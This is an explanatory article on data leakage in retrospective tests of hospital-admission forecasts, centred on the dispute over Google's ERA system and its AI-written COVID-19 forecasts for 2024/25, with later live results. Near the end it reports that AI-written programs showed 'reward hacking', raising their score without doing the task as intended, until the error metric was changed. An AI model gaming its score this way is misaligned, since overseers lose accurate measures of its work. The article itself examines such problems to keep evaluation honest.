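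One study compared models that used only past admissions with models that also used cases, counted either by report date or by a date close to the test. The differences were small overall, but using cases by test date made the forecasts less accurate at longer horizons and at important moments such as the Omicron peak of January 2022.

This negative result is fairly strong for cases by test date. The series did not help even with final data, whereas in real time its latest days are very incomplete because many test results have not arrived.

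The result is weaker for cases by report date, because using final data also removes the gaps in the admissions series. When recent admissions are incomplete, a second source can reveal what is missing, as emergency department data did for Delphi. Case reports might therefore help more in real time than they did in the idealised test.

Reich and colleagues could compare their models with each other because all had the same advantage. They could not have used the scores to show that any of these models would have beaten the Hub's archived forecasts.

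### Leaks that remain

An analyst can use the right version of the data for every forecast and still benefit from hindsight, for example when choosing model settings. Reich and colleagues tried 224 models for California and 168 for Massachusetts on forecasts from December 2020 to June 2021, then used the best model for each type of input in a test period that ended in May 2022.

Some models then did much worse than expected. During the test period, both states had stopped reporting cases at weekends and on holidays, so the data contained many zeros. The researchers changed how they smoothed the data, repeated the selection and ran the test again. They disclosed this and argued that a forecaster would have made a similar change in real time. That is plausible, but a forecaster would probably have noticed the problem only after making some bad forecasts, and the rerun removed those from the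 results.

While developing their model, O'Dea and Drake noticed that holidays distorted the mobility data at the end of the series, so they added a rule to handle this. Old versions of the data cannot show whether they would have thought of the rule before the first holiday.

A test can also use data that forecasters did not have when an input has no archived versions. Google began publishing its search data in September 2020, so McDonald and colleagues had no real-time versions for the first three months of their test. Throughout 2020, the data also appeared at least a week late. The researchers used final values with no delay, arguing that Google had no reason to revise the data and could have published it sooner.

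The search indicator was the only one that beat the basic model, on average, when cases were rising. This finding shows what search data might have contributed if published promptly, but a forecaster in autumn 2020 may not have been able to achieve the same gain, since a one-week delay is serious for a forecast one to three weeks ahead.

An archive that begins late limits which seasons an analyst can test. Sample data from ACCIDDA, the Atlantic Coast Center for Infectious Disease Dynamics and Analytics, list 517 COVID-19 admissions in New York for the week ending 8 August 2020. The oldest version shown is dated 17 November 2024, after more than four years in which the count could have been revised.

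Versions of the weekly NHSN series exist only from late 2024, so a fair test with it cannot cover earlier winters. If an analyst used the oldest version for a forecast date in January 2023, the model would receive counts with almost two years of corrections. Versions of the older daily series are a partial substitute, but admissions data first became available in November 2020.

Ahmed warns against treating the first archived value as the first published one. Calculating revisions from ACCIDDA's sample would show hardly any for 2020 to 2023, because the changes came before the archive began. A model trained on those years could learn to rely on early counts and then fail in a season when those counts are unreliable.

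### Models that have already read the answer

Using old versions of the data does not prevent leakage if the forecasting model was trained on information about the season being forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting with language models, distinguishes "feature leakage" through the inputs from "parametric leakage" through the model's weights. An "as of" query can prevent feature leakage but not parametric leakage.

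Suppose a language model has read that a winter wave was small and late, and a researcher asks it to write a forecasting program for that winter. The model might choose a program that predicts slow growth, even if it remembers no admissions counts and the program itself uses only old versions of the data.

A leak of this kind can greatly improve a score. If it moves a probability forecast a share *w* of the way towards the true answer, the squared error falls by

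$$b_0\,w(2-w)$$

where *b*₀ is the original squared error. Closing half the distance removes 75% of the error. The gain is largest where an honest forecast would have been worst, which in an epidemic often means the turning points. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tested this by planting leaked information in models that answered real forecasting questions. The measured effect grew with each increase in the leak and was concentrated in the hard questions, as the formula predicts.

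Detecting an unknown leak is harder. The survey reports that tests designed for text are unreliable for models trained on time series. These tests treat very accurate predictions as a sign of a leak, but a model can predict a smooth series well without having seen it.

Web search can also give a model information from after the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examined searches restricted to pages from before a cutoff date. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with documents free of later information, the same as without any search, and 0.108 with documents that leaked strongly. A researcher who trusted the date filter could have mistaken the better score for forecasting skill.

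One good safeguard is to use archived inputs and a model whose weights were public before the first forecast date, so the model cannot have been trained on data from the season being forecast. This limits retrospective tests to recent seasons and somewhat older models, and the researcher who writes the prompts still knows how the season turned out.

### Frozen benchmarks and live tests

Software for fair retrospective tests is still at an early stage. Bracher and Funk cite version 0.0.1 of EpiBenchmark, which Lemaitre, Przykucki and Liu released in 2026 at ACCIDDA. It provides a library of forecasting challenges and freezes a dated version of the outcomes, so that two researchers who score the same forecast get the same result. A fair test also needs the input data that were available on each forecast date, which frozen outcomes do not supply.

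ACCIDDA's forecasting package, acciddasuite, stores the version date in an "as_of" column, alongside the week, place and count. It checks the data, can apply a nowcast and then makes a forecast. The version dates in its sample data are Sundays, so the sample does not exactly match the data Hub teams had on Wednesdays.

Bracher and Funk argue that researchers should preferably test new models prospectively, by submitting forecasts to the Hubs. This avoids the need to reconstruct the inputs and ensures that no model has seen the outcome. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written models this way during the 2025/26 season.

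*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform for energy data that also requires forecasters to submit before the outcome exists. The platform had run more than 5,000 rounds on 186 series. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub has one round a week, so it accumulates rounds much more slowly.

A season of admissions forecasts also contains less information than the number of forecasts suggests. A wave often reaches many states at once, and a model that underestimates it will do so in most of them. If the score differences between two models have a correlation of ρ between any two places, *n* places are worth only

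$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 52 places and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 3.2. Successive weeks are correlated too. For this reason, Ahmed estimates uncertainty by resampling blocks of consecutive dates and keeping all series from the same date together. One season can therefore show that a model worked in that season, but it may not settle which of two similar models is better. Bracher and Funk note that relative performance can change markedly over time.

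Developers also cannot test every idea live. Reich and colleagues would have needed 224 parallel sets of submissions for California alone. It makes more sense to choose a model using archived versions of the data, then submit its forecasts for a season without changing it. If a team keeps changing the model during the season, the scores also measure the team's skill at improving it.

After a live season, the team can also check the archive by rerunning the frozen model on the archived version for each deadline and comparing the results with the forecasts it submitted. If the model involves no randomness, the two should be identical. A difference would mean that the archive has a missing, late or overly complete version for that date, and that other retrospective tests using the archive may also be wrong.

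## The dispute over AI-written forecasts for 2024/25

In 2026, *Nature* published a test in which an AI system from Google wrote programs to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions. For the 2024/25 season, the programs had a mean WIS 11% lower than the CDC ensemble's. But Google's team ran them on revised data, whereas the ensemble's forecasts were made during the season from early counts. In August 2026, Bracher and Funk argued that this difference explains almost all of the gain.

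### How ERA writes a forecasting program

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, by Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system for any task with a numerical score. The COVID-19 task was to fill in a Python function that takes past admissions and returns forecasts, which were scored by WIS.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a program, which ERA runs and scores. ERA then picks one of the existing programs, gives the model its code and score, and asks for a better version. It keeps every program along with a record of its parent, so the versions form a tree. The next program to rewrite is the program *u* with the highest value of

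$$R(u) + c\,\frac{1}{|T|}\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}$$

Here *R* increases with the program's rank by score, and |*T*| is the number of programs in the tree. *V* counts the program and all versions descended from it, *N* is the sum of *V* over the whole tree, and *c* is a constant that the team set to 1. The first term favours programs that score well, and the second favours programs the model has rarely built on. ERA can therefore return to an older version when a line of changes stops producing improvements.

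Each COVID-19 search produced 2,000 programs. A program took 1.2 minutes on average to run on an ordinary processor, so one search needed about 40 hours of computing time.

To check whether the tree helps, the team compared it with asking a model for 1,000 separate programs and keeping the best. On an influenza forecasting task using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a tree of 128 programs reached a WIS of 93.1, against 106.6 for the best separate program. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the scores were 72.7 and 92.4. Revised data cannot explain these differences, because both methods had the same data. However, the scores come from the same validation data that the search used to improve its programs, so they show that ERA is good at optimising a score but not that it forecasts new weeks well.

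### The test on the 2024/25 season

The team ran 14 searches, with start dates two weeks apart. Each search scored its programs on their forecasts for six consecutive weekly dates, called the validation window, and the best-scoring program then made the forecasts for the dates that followed. The first window ran from 5 October to 9 November 2024, and the program chosen in that search made forecasts from 16 November onward.

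The programs could use only admissions since August 2020 and each state's population. The team replaced missing admission counts with zeros so that the programs would run without errors, but this makes unreported weeks look like weeks with no admissions.

The resulting forecasts, named Google Retrospective, covered 52 jurisdictions for the current week and the next three. Their mean WIS was 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the CDC ensemble, and they beat the ensemble in most jurisdictions.

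Aygün and colleagues describe the task as predicting from "lagged and noisy real-time data". For the test, however, they used the data available on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, "thus ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". A forecast dated 28 December therefore started from a count that could have been corrected over the following four months. They were stricter in their genomics test, where they excluded a competing method for what they called data leakage, because it used information on which the scores depended.

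They attribute the lower WIS to "superior predictive accuracy across diverse temporal regimes, rather than statistical artifacts". They base this on charts for California, the District of Columbia, Florida, New York and Oklahoma, in which they see ERA's forecasts following the epidemic more closely, with better-calibrated intervals. Repeated searches also gave similar results.

Neither observation can show whether the results reflect skill or leakage. The repeated searches all used the same revised data. The charts plot archived forecasts next to final counts, so a forecast that started from a faulty early count looks bad. Bracher and Funk see signs of this in the published charts, especially for the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, where the ensemble's forecasts repeatedly fail to line up with the final counts for the preceding weeks. Both had among the three largest average revisions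 in Delphi's review of the season.

The stated data date cannot be right for every forecast. The team's list of forecast dates runs to 31 May. Bracher and Funk's re-analysis covers 1,430 combinations of jurisdiction and forecast date, which requires at least 28 weekly dates, and the 28th date counting from the Hub's first, 23 November, is also 31 May. The outcomes for the last weeks must therefore come from a later download. This probably has little effect on the season's average, because errors were small by spring.

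### The re-analysis

Google's team shared its forecasts with Bracher and Funk on request. For each of the 1,430 cases, Bracher and Funk compared the last count available at the time of the forecast with its final value. They then grouped the cases by the size of the change and, for each group, divided Google Retrospective's mean WIS by the ensemble's.

| Change in the last count | Share of cases | Relative WIS in this group | Relative WIS in this and all smaller groups |
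|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **In per cent** | | | |
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| **In admissions** | | | |
| At most 1 | 27% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 2–5 | 21% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 6–10 | 13% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 11–25 | 20% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| More than 25 | 19% | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The two sets of forecasts were equally good where the last count barely changed, but Google's had 31% less error where it changed by more than a quarter.

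The gain was also concentrated in a few cases. The nine cases with the largest revisions in admissions account for 20% of it, with a mean WIS of 88 for Google Retrospective and 189 for the ensemble. A single forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounts for 28%, with Google Retrospective's mean WIS at 49 and the ensemble's at 73. The Hub's usual deadline for that date would have been Christmas Day, and hospitals' reports for the latest week were due on Christmas Eve, so an incomplete count would not be surprising.

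Leaving out the nine cases would give means of about 25.5 and 28.1, still a 9% advantage for Google, and leaving out the December date instead gives about the same advantage. These concentrations are also less decisive because a few large errors contribute heavily to almost any difference in mean WIS. The comparison across groups is stronger evidence.

### Does leakage explain the whole gain?

Leakage predicts the pattern in the table, but the table also leaves much of the gain outside the most heavily revised cases. A rough calculation shows how much. Let *x* be the share of the ensemble's total WIS that comes from cases in which the last count changed by more than 25%. The overall ratio is then

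$$0.69x + 0.93(1-x) = 0.89$$

which gives *x* ≈ 0.17. These cases contribute 0.31 × 0.17, or about 0.05, of the total gain of 0.11. That is just under half, or between about 40% and 55% once rounding in the published ratios is taken into account. In the remaining cases, Google's forecasts still had 7% less error.

The result depends on how one measures revisions. By the same calculation, about three-quarters of the gain came from cases in which the count changed by more than 25 admissions. In the 61% of cases where it changed by ten or fewer, Google's advantage was only 2%.

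The middle groups are the hardest to explain. Google's forecasts had 8% less error where the last count changed by only 1–5%, but such a small error in the starting value would not normally matter that much. In the earlier example of a rule that carries the last count forward, a first report of 97 instead of 100 raises the expected WIS by less than 3%.

For a model that extrapolates the latest trend, the same 3% shortfall grows to 14% four weeks ahead. Revisions to earlier weeks, which the grouping ignores, could add to the error.

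Superior forecasting skill does not explain the table well either. A better model should also beat the ensemble when the data are sound, but Google's forecasts only tied with it where the last count was hardly revised. The tie appears whether the cutoff is a change of at most one admission, which mostly selects places with few patients, or a change of at most 1%, which can also include large states.

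Even this tie may overstate how well Google Retrospective performed. Hub teams that raised their latest counts or widened their intervals as a precaution would have scored worse in these cases, whereas Google's programs needed no such precautions.

The validation windows may also have included information from the future. The first window's last forecasts, dated 9 November, covered the weeks ending 9, 16, 23 and 30 November. The winning program then had to forecast from 16 November, when the outcomes for the last three of those weeks were still unknown. Unless the team excluded such outcomes, a quarter of the validation scores depended on weeks that a forecaster could not yet have seen.

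This could have led a search that compares 2,000 programs to favour those whose general behaviour suited the coming weeks, although it would not have given the programs a state's future admissions. Any such advantage would apply to revised and unrevised cases alike, so the tie in the unrevised cases becomes even less impressive.

Heavily revised weeks could also be harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to the data. Holidays, for example, delay reports but also change how people mix and when they seek care. A better model might therefore gain most in such weeks even without a leak. This is unlikely to be the main reason in the nine largest cases, where Bracher and Funk's charts show the ensemble starting from counts that later proved badly wrong.

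Aygün and colleagues have published their best programs, and rerunning these on archived versions of the data could settle much of the dispute. Bracher and Funk worked with the existing forecasts and report no such rerun.

Running the same programs on early counts might still underestimate what ERA could have achieved, because ERA chose them using data in which the last count was nearly always reliable. The search therefore did not reward programs for guarding against faulty last counts. Repeating the whole search on archived versions of the data would be fairer, but the first validation windows begin in October 2024, before those versions exist.

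Leakage very probably produced a large part of the gain, so the reported 11% does not show that ERA would have beaten the ensemble in real time. But the table does not establish that leakage produced "virtually the entire performance gain". ERA may have a real advantage of a few per cent, though the remaining difference could also be due to chance, since the ratios come from one season and have no uncertainty intervals.

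Bracher and Funk still call it impressive that ERA matched the ensemble. ERA did so without the emergency department or wastewater data that some Hub teams used. Bracher and Funk promised to link any reply from Google's team, but their manuscript contains no such link.

### The 14 models that beat the ensemble

The paper's abstract also claims that ERA generated 14 models that outperformed the CDC ensemble. These are separate from Google Retrospective. The team gave ERA short public descriptions of eight Hub models and had it write its own versions. They then used a language model to compare the models in pairs, and had ERA combine the best parts of each pair into a hybrid. Further ideas came from two other Google systems, Deep Research and AI co-scientist. The 14 models were ten hybrids, two based on Deep Research ideas, one based on an AI co-scientist idea, and one rewritten Hub model.

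Like Google Retrospective, all of them had the advantage of revised data. ERA's rewritten versions beat the original submissions in six of eight cases, and Aygün and colleagues note that the two exceptions lacked outside data that the original teams had used. ERA may have written better code, but the same method should also score better when it starts from revised counts, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

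The leak may have mattered less in this test than over the whole season. The test covered only three forecast dates, 5, 12 and 19 April 2025. On those dates, Google Retrospective had a WIS of 14.39, 12% worse than the ensemble's 12.85, so revised data evidently did not ensure a better score than the ensemble. The best of the 14 scored 11.63, about 9% better than the ensemble.

That model combined an estimate of how fast the virus was spreading with a forecast based on the same time of year in past seasons. The seasonal method, CMU-climate_baseline, was also one of the two methods used most often in the successful hybrids. Because it relies on earlier years, it depends less on the latest count than most methods do, so leakage may explain less of these hybrids' success.

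A bigger problem is that the test was short. Each model made 624 forecasts across 52 jurisdictions and four horizons, but they cover only six weeks. The team tried about 50 strategies. If all were roughly as good as the ensemble, chance alone would put many ahead of it over such a short period. At least nine did worse than the Hub's simple baseline.

Some agreement between the validation and test rankings is to be expected, because validation forecasts dated up to 29 March reached into April, and half of the 624 test forecasts were for weeks whose outcomes could already have counted in validation. The best model's second place in validation is therefore weaker evidence against luck than it seems. A team choosing a single model in early April would have had much weaker evidence for its choice than the list of 14 winners suggests.

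### The live test in 2025/26

The next season provided a fairer test because all of Google's forecasts were prospective, so later revisions could not leak into them. Google began submitting weekly influenza forecasts when CDC's challenge opened in November 2025, and it joined the COVID-19 Forecast Hub late that year, according to Google Research. It also submitted RSV forecasts.

Martinson and colleagues report that Google's forecasts "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC ensembles for all three diseases. Bracher and Funk call the real-time performance convincing and report that Google's entry topped the leader board for each disease. For COVID-19, these real-time results are much better evidence than the retrospective gain of 11%. But a first place does not show how large the lead was, and "matched or outperformed" could include ties with the ensemble.

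The study is not fully independent of the public leader boards for influenza and COVID-19, because Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician who runs them, co-wrote the study. He had also commented on the earlier ERA manuscript. But anyone can check the scores, since the submissions and the admissions data are public. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), for example, compares Google's COVID-19 forecasts with those of 19 other models, including the CDC ensemble and the baseline. It also charts the states with the largest recent revisions, because Delphi may have to replace their counts by hand.

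CDC's own assessment for influenza, *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), covers forecasts submitted from 22 November 2025 to 20 May 2026. Thirty-four teams contributed 53 models, of which 39 submitted at least 75% of the required forecasts and entered the ranking. Google's model came first, and Shamsi (2026) announced the result on the company's blog in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*.

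The FluSight ensemble, CDC's combined influenza forecast, came seventh and was one of only 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. But its national 50% and 95% intervals missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January, so other models could have improved on it when the trend changed quickly.

These results cannot support the 2024/25 claim because Google had changed the system. Google Retrospective used the single program that did best in validation, whereas the live entry combined many AI-written models. Combining forecasts tends to cancel out individual models' errors, which is also why the CDC ensemble is hard to beat.

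Martinson and colleagues also changed what the search optimises. In retrospective experiments, they found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented "reward hacking", in which a program improves its score without doing the task as intended. The COVID-19 searches for 2024/25 had used the ordinary WIS.

The live success makes it somewhat more plausible that the older system had some real skill, but it does not show how much of the 11% came from that skill, because the models were different.

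### Other AI studies that use Hub archives

Forecast Hubs attract AI developers because the task is easy to understand, the score is a number and the leaderboards are public. Bracher and Funk cite three further examples from 2026: *Simulation as supervision* by Dudley and colleagues, *Epievolve* by Lu and colleagues, and *From naive to foundation* by Wang, Li and Perra.

They write that retrospective studies of this kind "regularly fail" to reconstruct the data available at the time, but they do not count how many. Their example is Wang, Li and Perra, who merely list the use of final data as a limitation. Such a disclosure is honest but not very informative. Aygün and colleagues also disclosed the problem, but readers still could not tell whether their 11% gain would have shrunk slightly or disappeared with the data available at the time.

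Influpaint, a model that adapts the technique behind AI image generators to influenza, has a record of live forecasts instead. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports its results in CDC's influenza challenge, which the model entered in three successive seasons. In 2023/24, it ranked 20th of 27 models by relative WIS. Its score of 1.10 was worse than the baseline's, and its 90% intervals contained only 72% of outcomes. In 2024/25, after its developers had improved the method, it ranked first of 36 by mean WIS but 11th by relative WIS, at 0.71.

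The two rankings for 2024/25 may differ because models needed to submit only 70% of the weekly forecasts, and a plain mean does not adjust for skipped weeks. A developer who reported only the first ranking could claim to have beaten every other model, even without any leakage.
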